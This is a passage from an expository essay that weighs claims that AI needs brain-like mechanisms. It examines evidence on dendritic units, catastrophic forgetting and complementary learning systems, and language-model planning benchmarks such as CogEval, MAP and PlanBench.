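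Beniaguev and colleagues gave two more reasons for caution. They called the size of their network an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller one. They also noted that learning in a real neuron happens mainly at the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the imitating network. The later layers represent how the cell works and stay mostly fixed, so they add complexity but can store much less of what an animal learns.

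A single unit was enough to imitate the simplest model but far from enough for the pyramidal cell, so the experiment shows that the simulated cell's behavior is complicated. It does not show how much of that complexity the brain uses. The same group's 2026 study, which found that human neurons are harder to imitate than those of other mammals, has a similar gap. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (Steigman, 2026) presents the difficulty of imitation as a direct measure of computational power.

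### From complex neurons to claims about AI

Based on the 2021 result, Segev told Quanta Magazine, "We call for the replacement of the deep network technology." He wanted to replace each simple unit with one that represents a real neuron, which is "already — on its own — deep". According to the article, engineers could do this by replacing every unit with a five-layer network.

Segev was giving advice, and he named no ability that AI would lack without it. The proposed replacement would still consist of point neurons, with many of them wired into small groups. When asked about it, Zador called it "an open question, whether there's an actual computational advantage". His answer was more cautious than his view of language models at the time, and it has held up better.

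Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, came closer to saying that AI must resemble the brain in Quanta Magazine's 2025 article. Ramaswamy said that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does, and added, "I think adding biological detail would play a huge role in enabling this." This detail included the chemicals that adjust whole circuits as well as the properties of single cells. If the statement was about ability, the mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict it. It may be true if it was about reasoning by the same process as a brain, but that would not determine which problems a network can solve.

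The 2021 experiment is a good argument against the claim that point neurons can't support general intelligence, because the network that imitated the pyramidal cell was made of simple units. Replacing every neuron in a brain with a network like that would produce an enormous network of simple units that behaved much as the brain did. Simple units could therefore do whatever dendrites make possible, though perhaps with much more computation.

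One objection is that the imitation was imperfect, and small errors might build up over billions of cells. Larger imitating networks could reduce the errors but would require still more computation. A stronger objection is that the simulated cell's synapses did not change during the experiment, while a brain's synapses change constantly. The experiment therefore shows that simple units can reproduce a neuron's behavior at one point in its life, but not that they can reproduce how it learns. To defend the claim that dendrites are necessary, someone would still have to show that they allow a kind of learning that no network of simple units can match.

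AI developers don't have to copy the brain cell by cell. If they did, a thousandfold increase in computation could make general intelligence unreachable in practice. Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, about 1,400 times the number of weights in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The comparison is loose, because a brain also has to see, move and keep a body alive, but it gives no sign that simple units use parameters inefficiently for language.

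*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a more careful case for dendrites. It accepts that transformers compute a great deal at the level of the whole network, and describes a dendrite's shape as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others. A branched cell can detect certain combinations of inputs more easily, which would help a network on tasks that depend on those combinations but could hinder it on other tasks.

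### Networks with artificial dendrites

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) tested whether such a bias is useful. They built image classifiers in which each "dendrite" receives 16 pixels and connects to only one "cell body", and compared them with ordinary networks that had the same number of units but connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The table gives the best score for dendrites that received only a few pixels each.

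| Images | With dendrites | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Clothing | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Small color photos | 57.0% | 49.1% |

The gains in accuracy were mostly small, but the dendritic networks could match the ordinary ones with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights. The baseline was weak, though. Engineers have long used convolutional networks for images, and the ordinary network in the genomic bottleneck experiments classified 89% of small color photos correctly. Part of the benefit also came from having fewer connections. When Chavlis and Poirazi compared their networks with others whose connections were equally sparse but random, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Training the dendritic networks also required an extra step to prevent missing connections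 from forming, which added arithmetic.

Numenta, a company that bases its AI research on a theory of the cortex, used dendrites to supply context. In the design by Iyer and colleagues, each unit adds up its ordinary inputs. Its dendrites receive a separate signal about the current task, and the strongest response among them sets a multiplier between 0 and 1. If the ordinary total is 2, a dendritic response of 3 gives a multiplier of about 0.95 and a result of 1.9, while a response of −3 gives a multiplier of about 0.05 and a result of 0.1. Only the most active units in each layer then pass on a signal.

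Iyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to learn several tasks at once, and on handwritten digits whose pixels they rearranged differently for each task. Different tasks came to use different groups of units, so learning one did less damage to another. The results were competitive with those of specialized methods in both settings. The abstract goes further, describing such changing situations as "typically impossible for traditional ANNs to solve". Because of the word "typically", this stops short of claiming that dendrites are necessary, which two small benchmarks could not have established.

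A more recent paper, *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026), compared a dendritic network directly with a transformer. It tested small networks on working out a rule from examples in their input. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a score near 0 means useless ones. The transformer did best on problems with 25 dimensions, scoring 0.99. On problems with 40 or 50 dimensions, it failed completely, while the dendritic network stayed above 0.5.

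The paper attributes this to a limit of the transformer's architecture, but its results cast doubt on that. At 30 dimensions, two of the six transformers reached about 0.98, so the architecture could represent a solution, but training usually failed to find it. At 25 dimensions, five times as much training had raised the transformer's average from 0.58 to 0.99, so more training might help with the harder versions too.

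The most informative test so far came from Wu, Zhao and colleagues, including Poirazi, in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). They put dendritic units into ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, and trained it on 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories. They gave the networks they compared equal numbers of weights. For example, a layer of 8 point neurons with 8 inputs each has 64 weights, as does a layer of 4 neurons with 4 branches each and 4 inputs per branch.

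With equal numbers of weights, the dendritic networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. This held when the researchers removed 85% of the weights, and in further tests with speech and transformers. Wu and colleagues concluded that the extra learning capacity in earlier studies probably came from sparse connections and small units, not from the way dendrites process their inputs. Dendrites did reduce communication between neurons, because networks with a quarter as many neurons could do equally well, and each neuron sends only one signal onward however many branches it has.

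### The 20-watt brain

That saving matters because moving data can use far more energy than computing with it. In the figures Wu and colleagues cite, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, some 65,000 times as much. Communication also takes a lot of energy and space in the brain, and a neuron saves both by combining thousands of inputs on its branches before sending anything down a long fiber.

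The efficiency claim is therefore strongest when applied to energy. "There is no way a neural network could ever operate with just [20] watts," Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine, referring to the power a human brain uses. Taken literally, this is wrong, since phones run small networks on less. But by the end of 2026, nobody had built a network that had the full range of human abilities and ran on 20 watts.

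The size of the brain's advantage is harder to establish. Leo Kozachkov, then at IBM Research, told the magazine that researchers disagree about what to compare, because a brain's "training" might include hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Copying more biology would not always save energy, either. Ramaswamy acknowledged that a network with too much detail needs more resources to run, and spoke of finding a "sweet spot". The savings that Wu and colleagues describe also depend partly on hardware, since many of their estimates are for an idealized chip, although they also ran some tests on GPUs.

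No developer of a leading AI model has announced that it uses dendritic units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the transformer's feed-forward layers as ordinary fully connected networks, and Steigman wrote in July 2026 that the best systems rely on "highly simplified units". Companies keep many details of their models secret, so an exception is possible. The closest parallel to dendrites that Wu and colleagues found in today's language models is the mixture of experts, which combines the outputs of several subnetworks. Those subnetworks often run on different machines, so combining their outputs requires the long-distance communication that dendrites avoid.

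## Catastrophic forgetting and the brain's two memory systems

Numenta designed its dendritic networks partly to fix a weakness that psychologists found in artificial networks in the late 1980s. A network that trains on one task and then on another can lose almost all of its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Learning Spanish doesn't make a person suddenly unable to add. One influential theory is that brains avoid catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems that learn at different speeds, and some of its supporters have argued that AI needs two as well.

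### How new training destroys old knowledge

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with simple addition. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that they trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 it was 0%.

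People forget too, but more gradually. In a classic experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then learned a new adjective for each syllable. After they had learned the new pairs as well as they could, they still recalled more than half of the old ones. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares this with McCloskey and Cohen's network, which lost nearly all the old pairs before it got a single new one right.

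A network with only two weights can show why this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is −1. Training on task A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because its input is 0. The network's answer to task B is now 1, which is 2 too high. Since both inputs are 1, training on task B lowers both weights equally, by 1 each. The network then gets task B right, but its answer to task A falls from 1 to 0.

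| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B in alternation | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

One set of weights can solve both tasks, but training on B alone misses it because errors on A no longer affect the weights. If the trainer alternates between correcting A and correcting B, the answer to A after each turn of B rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1. Mixing old and new examples like this is called interleaved learning. It works well, but the trainer has to keep the old examples.

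Forgetting also depends on how much the tasks overlap. If task B had used only the second input, the tasks would have shared no weights, and neither could have disturbed the other. Many early remedies reduced overlap, but French notes that they also made networks worse at generalizing. Shared weights let a network trained on robins and canaries make good guesses about sparrows.

### A fast store and a slow learner

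McClelland and colleagues used this failure to explain why new memories need the hippocampus when old ones don't. A patient known as HM had shown this pattern after a surgeon removed large parts of his hippocampus and nearby tissue. His intellect was intact, and so were his memories from long before the operation. But he could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation.

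Their answer is the theory of complementary learning systems. The cortex changes its synapses only slightly with each experience, so it gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus can store a single episode quickly, using a small set of cells that overlaps little with the sets for other episodes. Later, often during sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the episode, and the cortex learns a little more from it, in between learning from other experiences. After enough of this reactivation, which neuroscientists call replay, the cortex can recall the episode without the hippocampus.

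McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to show what could go wrong without the hippocampus. They trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones slowed learning but did very little damage to what the network already knew.

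The theory's best early evidence came from amnesia that affected recent memories more than older ones. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience did no better than chance when tested on it, while rats with later damage did much better. Forgetting alone would have lowered scores after the longer delay, so the higher scores suggest that the memory had become less dependent on the hippocampus. In people, this change can take 15 years or more.

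Recordings from sleeping rats support the idea of replay. Hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it slept afterward, but had not done so when it slept beforehand. These recordings alone don't show that replay affects memory, but *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) cites later experiments in which disrupting the bursts of activity that carry replay impaired rats' long-term memory.

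Having a hippocampus doesn't always prevent catastrophic forgetting, though. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they took as long to learn it as they had the first time. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory because the cortex can learn some things quickly. Rats took weeks to learn where in an arena to find food for each of six flavors. They then learned the locations for two new flavors in one trial each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. New information that fits what an animal already knows can apparently enter the cortex within days. The penguin simulation had tested only information that conflicted with what the network had learned. The revision became important for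 large AI models, which have already learned a great deal before they are trained on anything new.

### What the theory's supporters concluded about AI

The 2016 paper also contains the strongest claim about machines. According to its abstract, the theory holds that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". The paper later calls continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing old ones, a prerequisite for artificial agents "we would consider truly intelligent". Demis Hassabis, who headed Google DeepMind, and Dharshan Kumaran, who worked there, co-wrote the paper, so these claims came from people working in AI. The claim about continual learning is harder to judge than the one about two learning systems, because the paper names no task that an agent without continual learning would fail, and one could always deny that a very capable machine is "truly" intelligent.

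DeepMind had already built replay into its 2015 network that learned to play many Atari games as well as people. The network stored recent moments of play and trained on random samples of them, so that long stretches of similar moments could not dominate its learning. Kumaran told R&D World that parts of the design "were inspired by complementary learning systems theory". But Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique in reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the theory appeared, so neuroscience was not the only way to arrive at the technique.

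The January 2026 workshop report applies the argument to language models. Fellous and colleagues point out that animals learn over many time scales, while a language model has only two, a long pretraining and then use, during which its weights don't change. They write that "LLMs do not have long-term memories" and that attempts to add continual learning degrade what the models learned first. A model's weights do store an enormous number of facts long term, so the statement about memory is wrong if taken literally. They probably meant that a model can't add to those facts during use, because they go on to say that assistants and tutors will need a long-term memory "that can be updated".

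They propose connections that change at different speeds, signals that control when to learn, and a fast memory modeled on the hippocampus. Their claim is milder than the 2016 one because they don't predict that AI will stall without these additions.

AI researchers often agree that continual learning is the goal. Hou, Zhang and colleagues write in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) that a genuinely general intelligence has to keep updating its knowledge and skills as the world changes. They are much less committed to any particular mechanism, and their survey covers dozens that are unrelated to the hippocampus.

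### Protecting the weights that matter

The best-known attempt to borrow a solution from the brain used different biology. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines on its dendrites grow and stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. If researchers erase only those spines, the mouse loses the skill. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016; journal version 2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues inferred that the cortex protects old skills by making certain synapses hard to change. The team, which included Hassabis and Kumaran, called the lack of continual learning a "key barrier" to artificial general intelligence.

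Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the ordinary error on the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θᵢᴬ is its value after training on the old task A. Fᵢ measures how much the network's answers on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty works like springs that pull the weights back toward their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that task A depends on most.

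In the two-weight example, w₁ has an importance of 1 for task A, and w₂ has an importance of 0 because its input in that task was 0. The penalty keeps w₁ at 1 and lets training lower w₂ to −2, which solves both tasks. If the penalty held both weights equally, with λ and both importances set to 1, training would settle at w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = −2/3. The network would then answer 1/3 on task A instead of 1, and −1/3 on task B instead of −1.

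Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a network could learn many versions of a handwritten digit task in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as one point per game. Without the penalty, the total stayed below one point, but with it the agents learned to play several games. These agents also had a replay memory for each game, a module that recognized which game they were playing, and a few weights reserved for each game, so the penalty was only partly responsible for their performance.

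The digit result counts against the claim that an agent must have two learning systems, since one network with selectively protected weights kept its old skills, but the test was small. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) compared several remedies and found that all did significantly worse than training on all the data together. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a later replication on digits, confirmed that the penalty used to protect weights greatly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

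### Forgetting in large models

Large models gave reason to hope that forgetting would lessen without help from biology. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported that pretrained networks forget less as they get bigger. They suggested that larger networks represent different things with less overlap, according to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2024). French's review includes an early hint that pretraining reduces forgetting. In the 1990s, researchers found that a network pretrained on a random sample from an orderly domain no longer forgot catastrophically when it learned more of the same domain. The rats that learned new flavors in one trial may have benefited from earlier learning in a similar way.

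The evidence on size is mixed, though. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more as they trained on a series of new tasks. Larger models may forget more because they have more knowledge to lose. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that in one earlier study, the benefit of size disappeared with longer training.

Replay has been more dependable. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim's team trained models with up to 10 billion weights on new text mixed with a small share of the old, and the models learned the new material with close to negligible loss. The workshop report's claim, made two years later, that attempts to teach models new material degrade them is therefore too sweeping. It is more accurate when the old data are unavailable.

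Han, Song and Park (2026) studied that harder case in *A Deafening Silence*, using models with up to 12 billion weights. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score possible next tokens, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. In a test on Korean text, combining this change with replay removed 80%. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's text, plausibly because the model trains on its own answers and so its behavior changes less.

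A network can retain traces of facts it seems to have forgotten. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching twenty facts, one after another, to several models from the Qwen3 family. In some cases, a model could no longer use an earlier fact but still gave it a raised probability. Decades earlier, researchers had seen something similar when networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned it very quickly. The Qwen3 models could also recite a new fact more easily than they could use it, although training on varied examples helped. Recitation tests therefore understate how hard it is to add even one new fact properly.

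A network that didn't forget could still lose its plasticity, or ability to learn, a problem that Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. They prevented this loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights. Neither a hippocampus nor replay, as the 1995 theory describes them, addresses this problem.

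### How AI became useful with fixed weights

Language models became useful before anyone had solved these problems, because their developers worked around them. A model can learn a lot within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a user pastes in the rules of a newly invented card game, the model can play it at once. One exposure is enough because attention can look up any earlier part of the text, and nothing in the weights is overwritten. But the model retains nothing from the conversation after it ends.

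Software can keep some of it by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to later conversations, as ChatGPT has done since 2024. *DYNA* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that stores new facts in a network of linked entries without changing the language model. Likewise, in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, whatever GPT-6.2 Astra learned from practice was in its saved notes and code, not in its weights.

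Developers also train new versions from time to time, with new data mixed in. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* already described storing the examples and retraining as a common solution in 2017. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had thought replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored material would grow with each task. Text turned out to be cheap to store, although the computing needed to train on it is expensive. At four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

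At the end of 2026, models' weights still usually stayed fixed during use, and learning took place between versions. Forgetting is only part of the reason. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights, so any update puts their findings in doubt. The concern is reasonable, since Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training on new tasks eroded models' safety behavior as well as their general ability. Some experimental systems do learn during use. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, updates a model's weights by rehearsing experiences collected while the model was in use.

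### Did engineers rebuild the hippocampus?

The workaround resembles the theory closely enough that its supporters could claim it as a success.

| In the brain | In an AI product | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| The hippocampus stores an episode quickly | The context window and saved notes | They can keep the exact wording |
| The cortex learns slowly from many experiences | The weights | They do not change in use |
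| Replay gradually teaches the cortex | The next training run | It may come months later, and may leave out a user's notes |

Kumaran and colleagues had pointed to this resemblance in 2016. They discussed networks with an external memory that could answer "where is the milk?" by finding a stored sentence about who left it and then another about where that person went. If a second learning system means any fast memory store alongside slowly changing weights, then every widely used assistant had one by 2026, and nothing has contradicted the claim that agents need both. But this definition also counts a text file as a learning system, so an engineer can learn very little from it about what to build. The attention mechanism came out of machine translation research and doesn't require a model of the hippocampus.

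A stricter reading is that an agent must keep changing its own weights throughout its life. The deployed models are counterexamples to this for many separate abilities, including advanced mathematics and programming, but not yet for general intelligence, because no AI can do the full range of things people can.

A language model is like HM with a notebook in that both have old knowledge and form no new memories of their own. But patients with this kind of amnesia still get better at skills such as tracing a figure in a mirror, even if they can't remember practicing, whereas a model whose weights are fixed doesn't improve with practice. The model can also hold the full text of a novel in its context while answering questions about it, which is more than any such patient could keep in mind.

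Notes work best for lessons that can be written down and looked up. They work less well for patterns spread thinly across a lot of experience, which the cortex is supposed to learn. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied such a case at Bosch, where a model has to predict when machines will need maintenance. Over five years, the company introduced 25 product configurations, and the machines generated too much sensor data to store it all and keep retraining. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Five years of sensor readings would be too much for a context window to hold or a short note to replace.

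The same gap may exist, less obviously, in office work. A new employee who spends a year dealing with customers learns which complaints are serious, often without being able to state a rule. An AI agent can save a note about every complaint, but it has to retrieve the right ones later, and reading ten notes doesn't replace having learned from ten thousand complaints. Similarly, a note that penguins can't fly will help a model answer questions about penguins but won't change what it has learned about birds in general.

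## Cognitive maps, the prefrontal cortex and whether language models can plan

The hippocampus, which stores new episodes quickly, also helps animals find their way. Edward Tolman studied rats that had explored a maze with no food in it, at a time when many psychologists believed that animals learn only from reward. When food appeared, the rats soon found the shortest way to it. Rats that knew a maze could also take shortcuts they had never walked. In a 1948 paper, Tolman concluded that rats had a cognitive map, an internal record of how places connect.

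Neuroscientists later found cells that could support such a map, including place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the neighboring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor, so together the cells could work as a coordinate system. These discoveries earned the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine.

Besides a map, choosing a route requires holding the goal in mind, trying out steps and rejecting the bad ones. Neuroscientists assign much of this work to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, from the University of Cambridge, the neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar describes the prefrontal cortex as a "simulator" that tests possible actions on a map stored in the hippocampus.

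### A route and a map

Suppose a building has a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50. Someone who has memorized the best route knows "2, 4, 6", while someone with a map knows six separate connections: lobby–1, lobby–2, 1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 4–6.

Suppose someone locks the door between rooms 4 and 6 and opens a new way from the lobby to room 6 through rooms 7 and 8. The memorized route is now blocked at the locked door. Updating the map means removing one connection and adding three, after which a search outward from the lobby finds the detour.

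| Steps from the lobby | Rooms within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 7 |
| 2 | 3 (from 1), 4 (from 2), 8 (from 7) |
| 3 | 5 (from 3), 6 (from 8) |

Tracing back from room 6 gives 8 and then 7, so the right door leads to room 7. Before the change, a correct answer could have come from either kind of knowledge. The detour is a better test, but still a weak one if the question describes the whole new route, because then there is little left to work out.

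### What CogEval found

The building comes from a set of tests that Ida Momennejad, who studies planning in people and AI at Microsoft Research, designed with colleagues in 2023. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* adapted experiments that volunteers had done with pictures or videos, turning them into text, so models were unlikely to have seen the problems in training. The tests used six graphs, from the simple building to networks of 15 or 16 points in dense clusters. The points could stand for rooms, people or objects. The eight models tested included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early version of Claude.

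GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.55 on one version of the detour task, and 0.21 when a change in the rewards required a new plan. In one clustered network, it failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place in the next cluster. Making its answers more random never raised its success rate on that task above 10%.

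When the models failed, they invented connections, took longer paths than necessary, or went around in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans used a connection that didn't exist. Yet the models did well when the researchers asked them to list which places were connected, so they had the information but couldn't reliably use it to build a route.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had little or no ability to use cognitive maps, and that their successes on simple graphs probably came from routes already laid out in the question. An earlier version, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), had the subtitle "No Emergent Planning". The researchers dropped it from the later version but still wrote that language models "need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex". They then proposed, more mildly, that these brain regions could inspire additions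 to language models.

The study had no human scores on the same text, so it can't show how far the models were behind people. On one shortcut task, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00, but on a similar task with a teleportation portal, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.50. GPT-4 also still struggled with longer paths even when the researchers told it how to search.

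### A planner modeled on the prefrontal cortex

If models could do each part of planning but not combine the parts, a program might combine them instead. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) presents such a program, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). It sends GPT-4 a series of short requests, each with instructions for a different job.

One module breaks the goal into subgoals. The Actor proposes two moves, and the Monitor rejects any that break the rules and outputs the reason. The Predictor predicts the result of each remaining move, and the Evaluator estimates how many steps would be left after it. The program searches two moves ahead, makes the most promising move and repeats the process until the Orchestrator judges that the program has reached the goal.

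Mondal and colleagues matched most of these jobs to parts of the prefrontal region. The anterior cingulate cortex detects conflicts, as the Monitor does. The orbitofrontal cortex helps predict and evaluate outcomes, and the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex helps divide a task and coordinate the pieces.

One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, neuropsychologists have long used it to study deficits in planning, and the three-disk version is equivalent to finding a path through a graph of 27 states. Mondal and colleagues replaced the disks with numbers in lists so that GPT-4 could not simply recall the puzzle from its training text.

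| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with examples of step-by-step reasoning | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path of four steps | 20% | 47% | 95% |
| Detour | 54% | 69% | 85% |
| Changed rewards | 31% | 54% | 48% |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11% | 42% | 74% |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| Disguised block stacking | 0.2% | 10.6% | 27.4% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, MAP never proposed an illegal move. Without its Monitor, 31% of its moves were illegal and its success rate with three disks fell from 74% to 27%. Part of MAP's advantage came from its instructions, which included a strategy for dividing up the puzzle. But when GPT-4 got the same strategy along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it solved only 50% of the puzzles. MAP also needed many requests, about 43 per puzzle.

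The journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, presents these gains as a benefit of cognitive neuroscience. The gains show that checking and looking ahead helped GPT-4, but it is harder to show that the brain was needed as a guide. Mondal and colleagues trace tree search and subgoals to AI programs of the 1950s, and several other modules to reinforcement learning. A planner based only on that older work might have looked much the same, though the Monitor, the most useful part, had no obvious counterpart in earlier reinforcement learning algorithms.

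In a talk with the same title as the journal article, Momennejad called this line of work a blueprint for future architectures "beyond transformers", although MAP ran entirely on transformers.

### The same claim from computer scientists

Some computer scientists reached a similar conclusion without appealing to the brain. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can suggest plans but can't reliably produce or check them. They proposed pairing a model with a separate program that verifies each plan, much as the Monitor does.

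Their evidence came largely from PlanBench, a benchmark they had introduced in 2022. In its Blocksworld problems, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. "Mystery" Blocksworld has the same logic but disguises the names of the objects and actions. Both versions should be equally hard for a program that reasons only from the rules. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no such model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. They took this as a sign that the models were retrieving something like a remembered answer, and thought such models unlikely ever to do the reasoning that planning requires.

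The same paper tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, within about a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had scored zero. On plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, its score dropped to 23.6%. It recognized only 27% of impossible problems as impossible and usually produced a plan anyway. A conventional planning program solved all 600 problems in each of the three versions, in about a quarter of a second per problem.

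Valmeekam and colleagues responded by putting o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", and kept their conclusion about ordinary language models. This was reasonable because o1 was trained differently, and they guessed that reinforcement learning had taught it to choose useful reasoning steps. But the new category also narrowed "language models can't plan" to a claim about one way of training them. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), still recommended an outside verifier because o1 made mistakes.

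### Planning scores in 2025 and 2026

Later models did far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the standard PlanBench problems. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. An updated version added models from 2026.

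| System | Tasks solved, plain | Tasks solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The disguise had stopped nearly every model in 2024, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with it than without it. Its written reasoning shows that in four of the domains it often recognized the puzzle from its structure, as it did with a box-pushing puzzle. Training on similar puzzles may have helped. But in the four domains it did not recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks than in the plain version.

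The domain closest to Momennejad's graphs is Transport, where trucks deliver packages along roads between places. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of the 45 plain tasks and 34 of the disguised ones. These results don't show how it would have done on CogEval itself, but a model that kept inventing roads could not have solved the tasks, since the checker rejects any plan with an impossible move.

The conventional planners stayed ahead in some domains. In Rovers, which involves managing the resources of exploration vehicles, the best conventional planner solved 34 of 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, while the language models needed clusters of GPUs. The comparison counted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to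 find the shortest possible plan.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that reasoning models had reached a limit also came from computer science. Researchers at Apple published it between o1's release and these results. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that could be made steadily harder, including the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On moderately hard ones, reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored zero.

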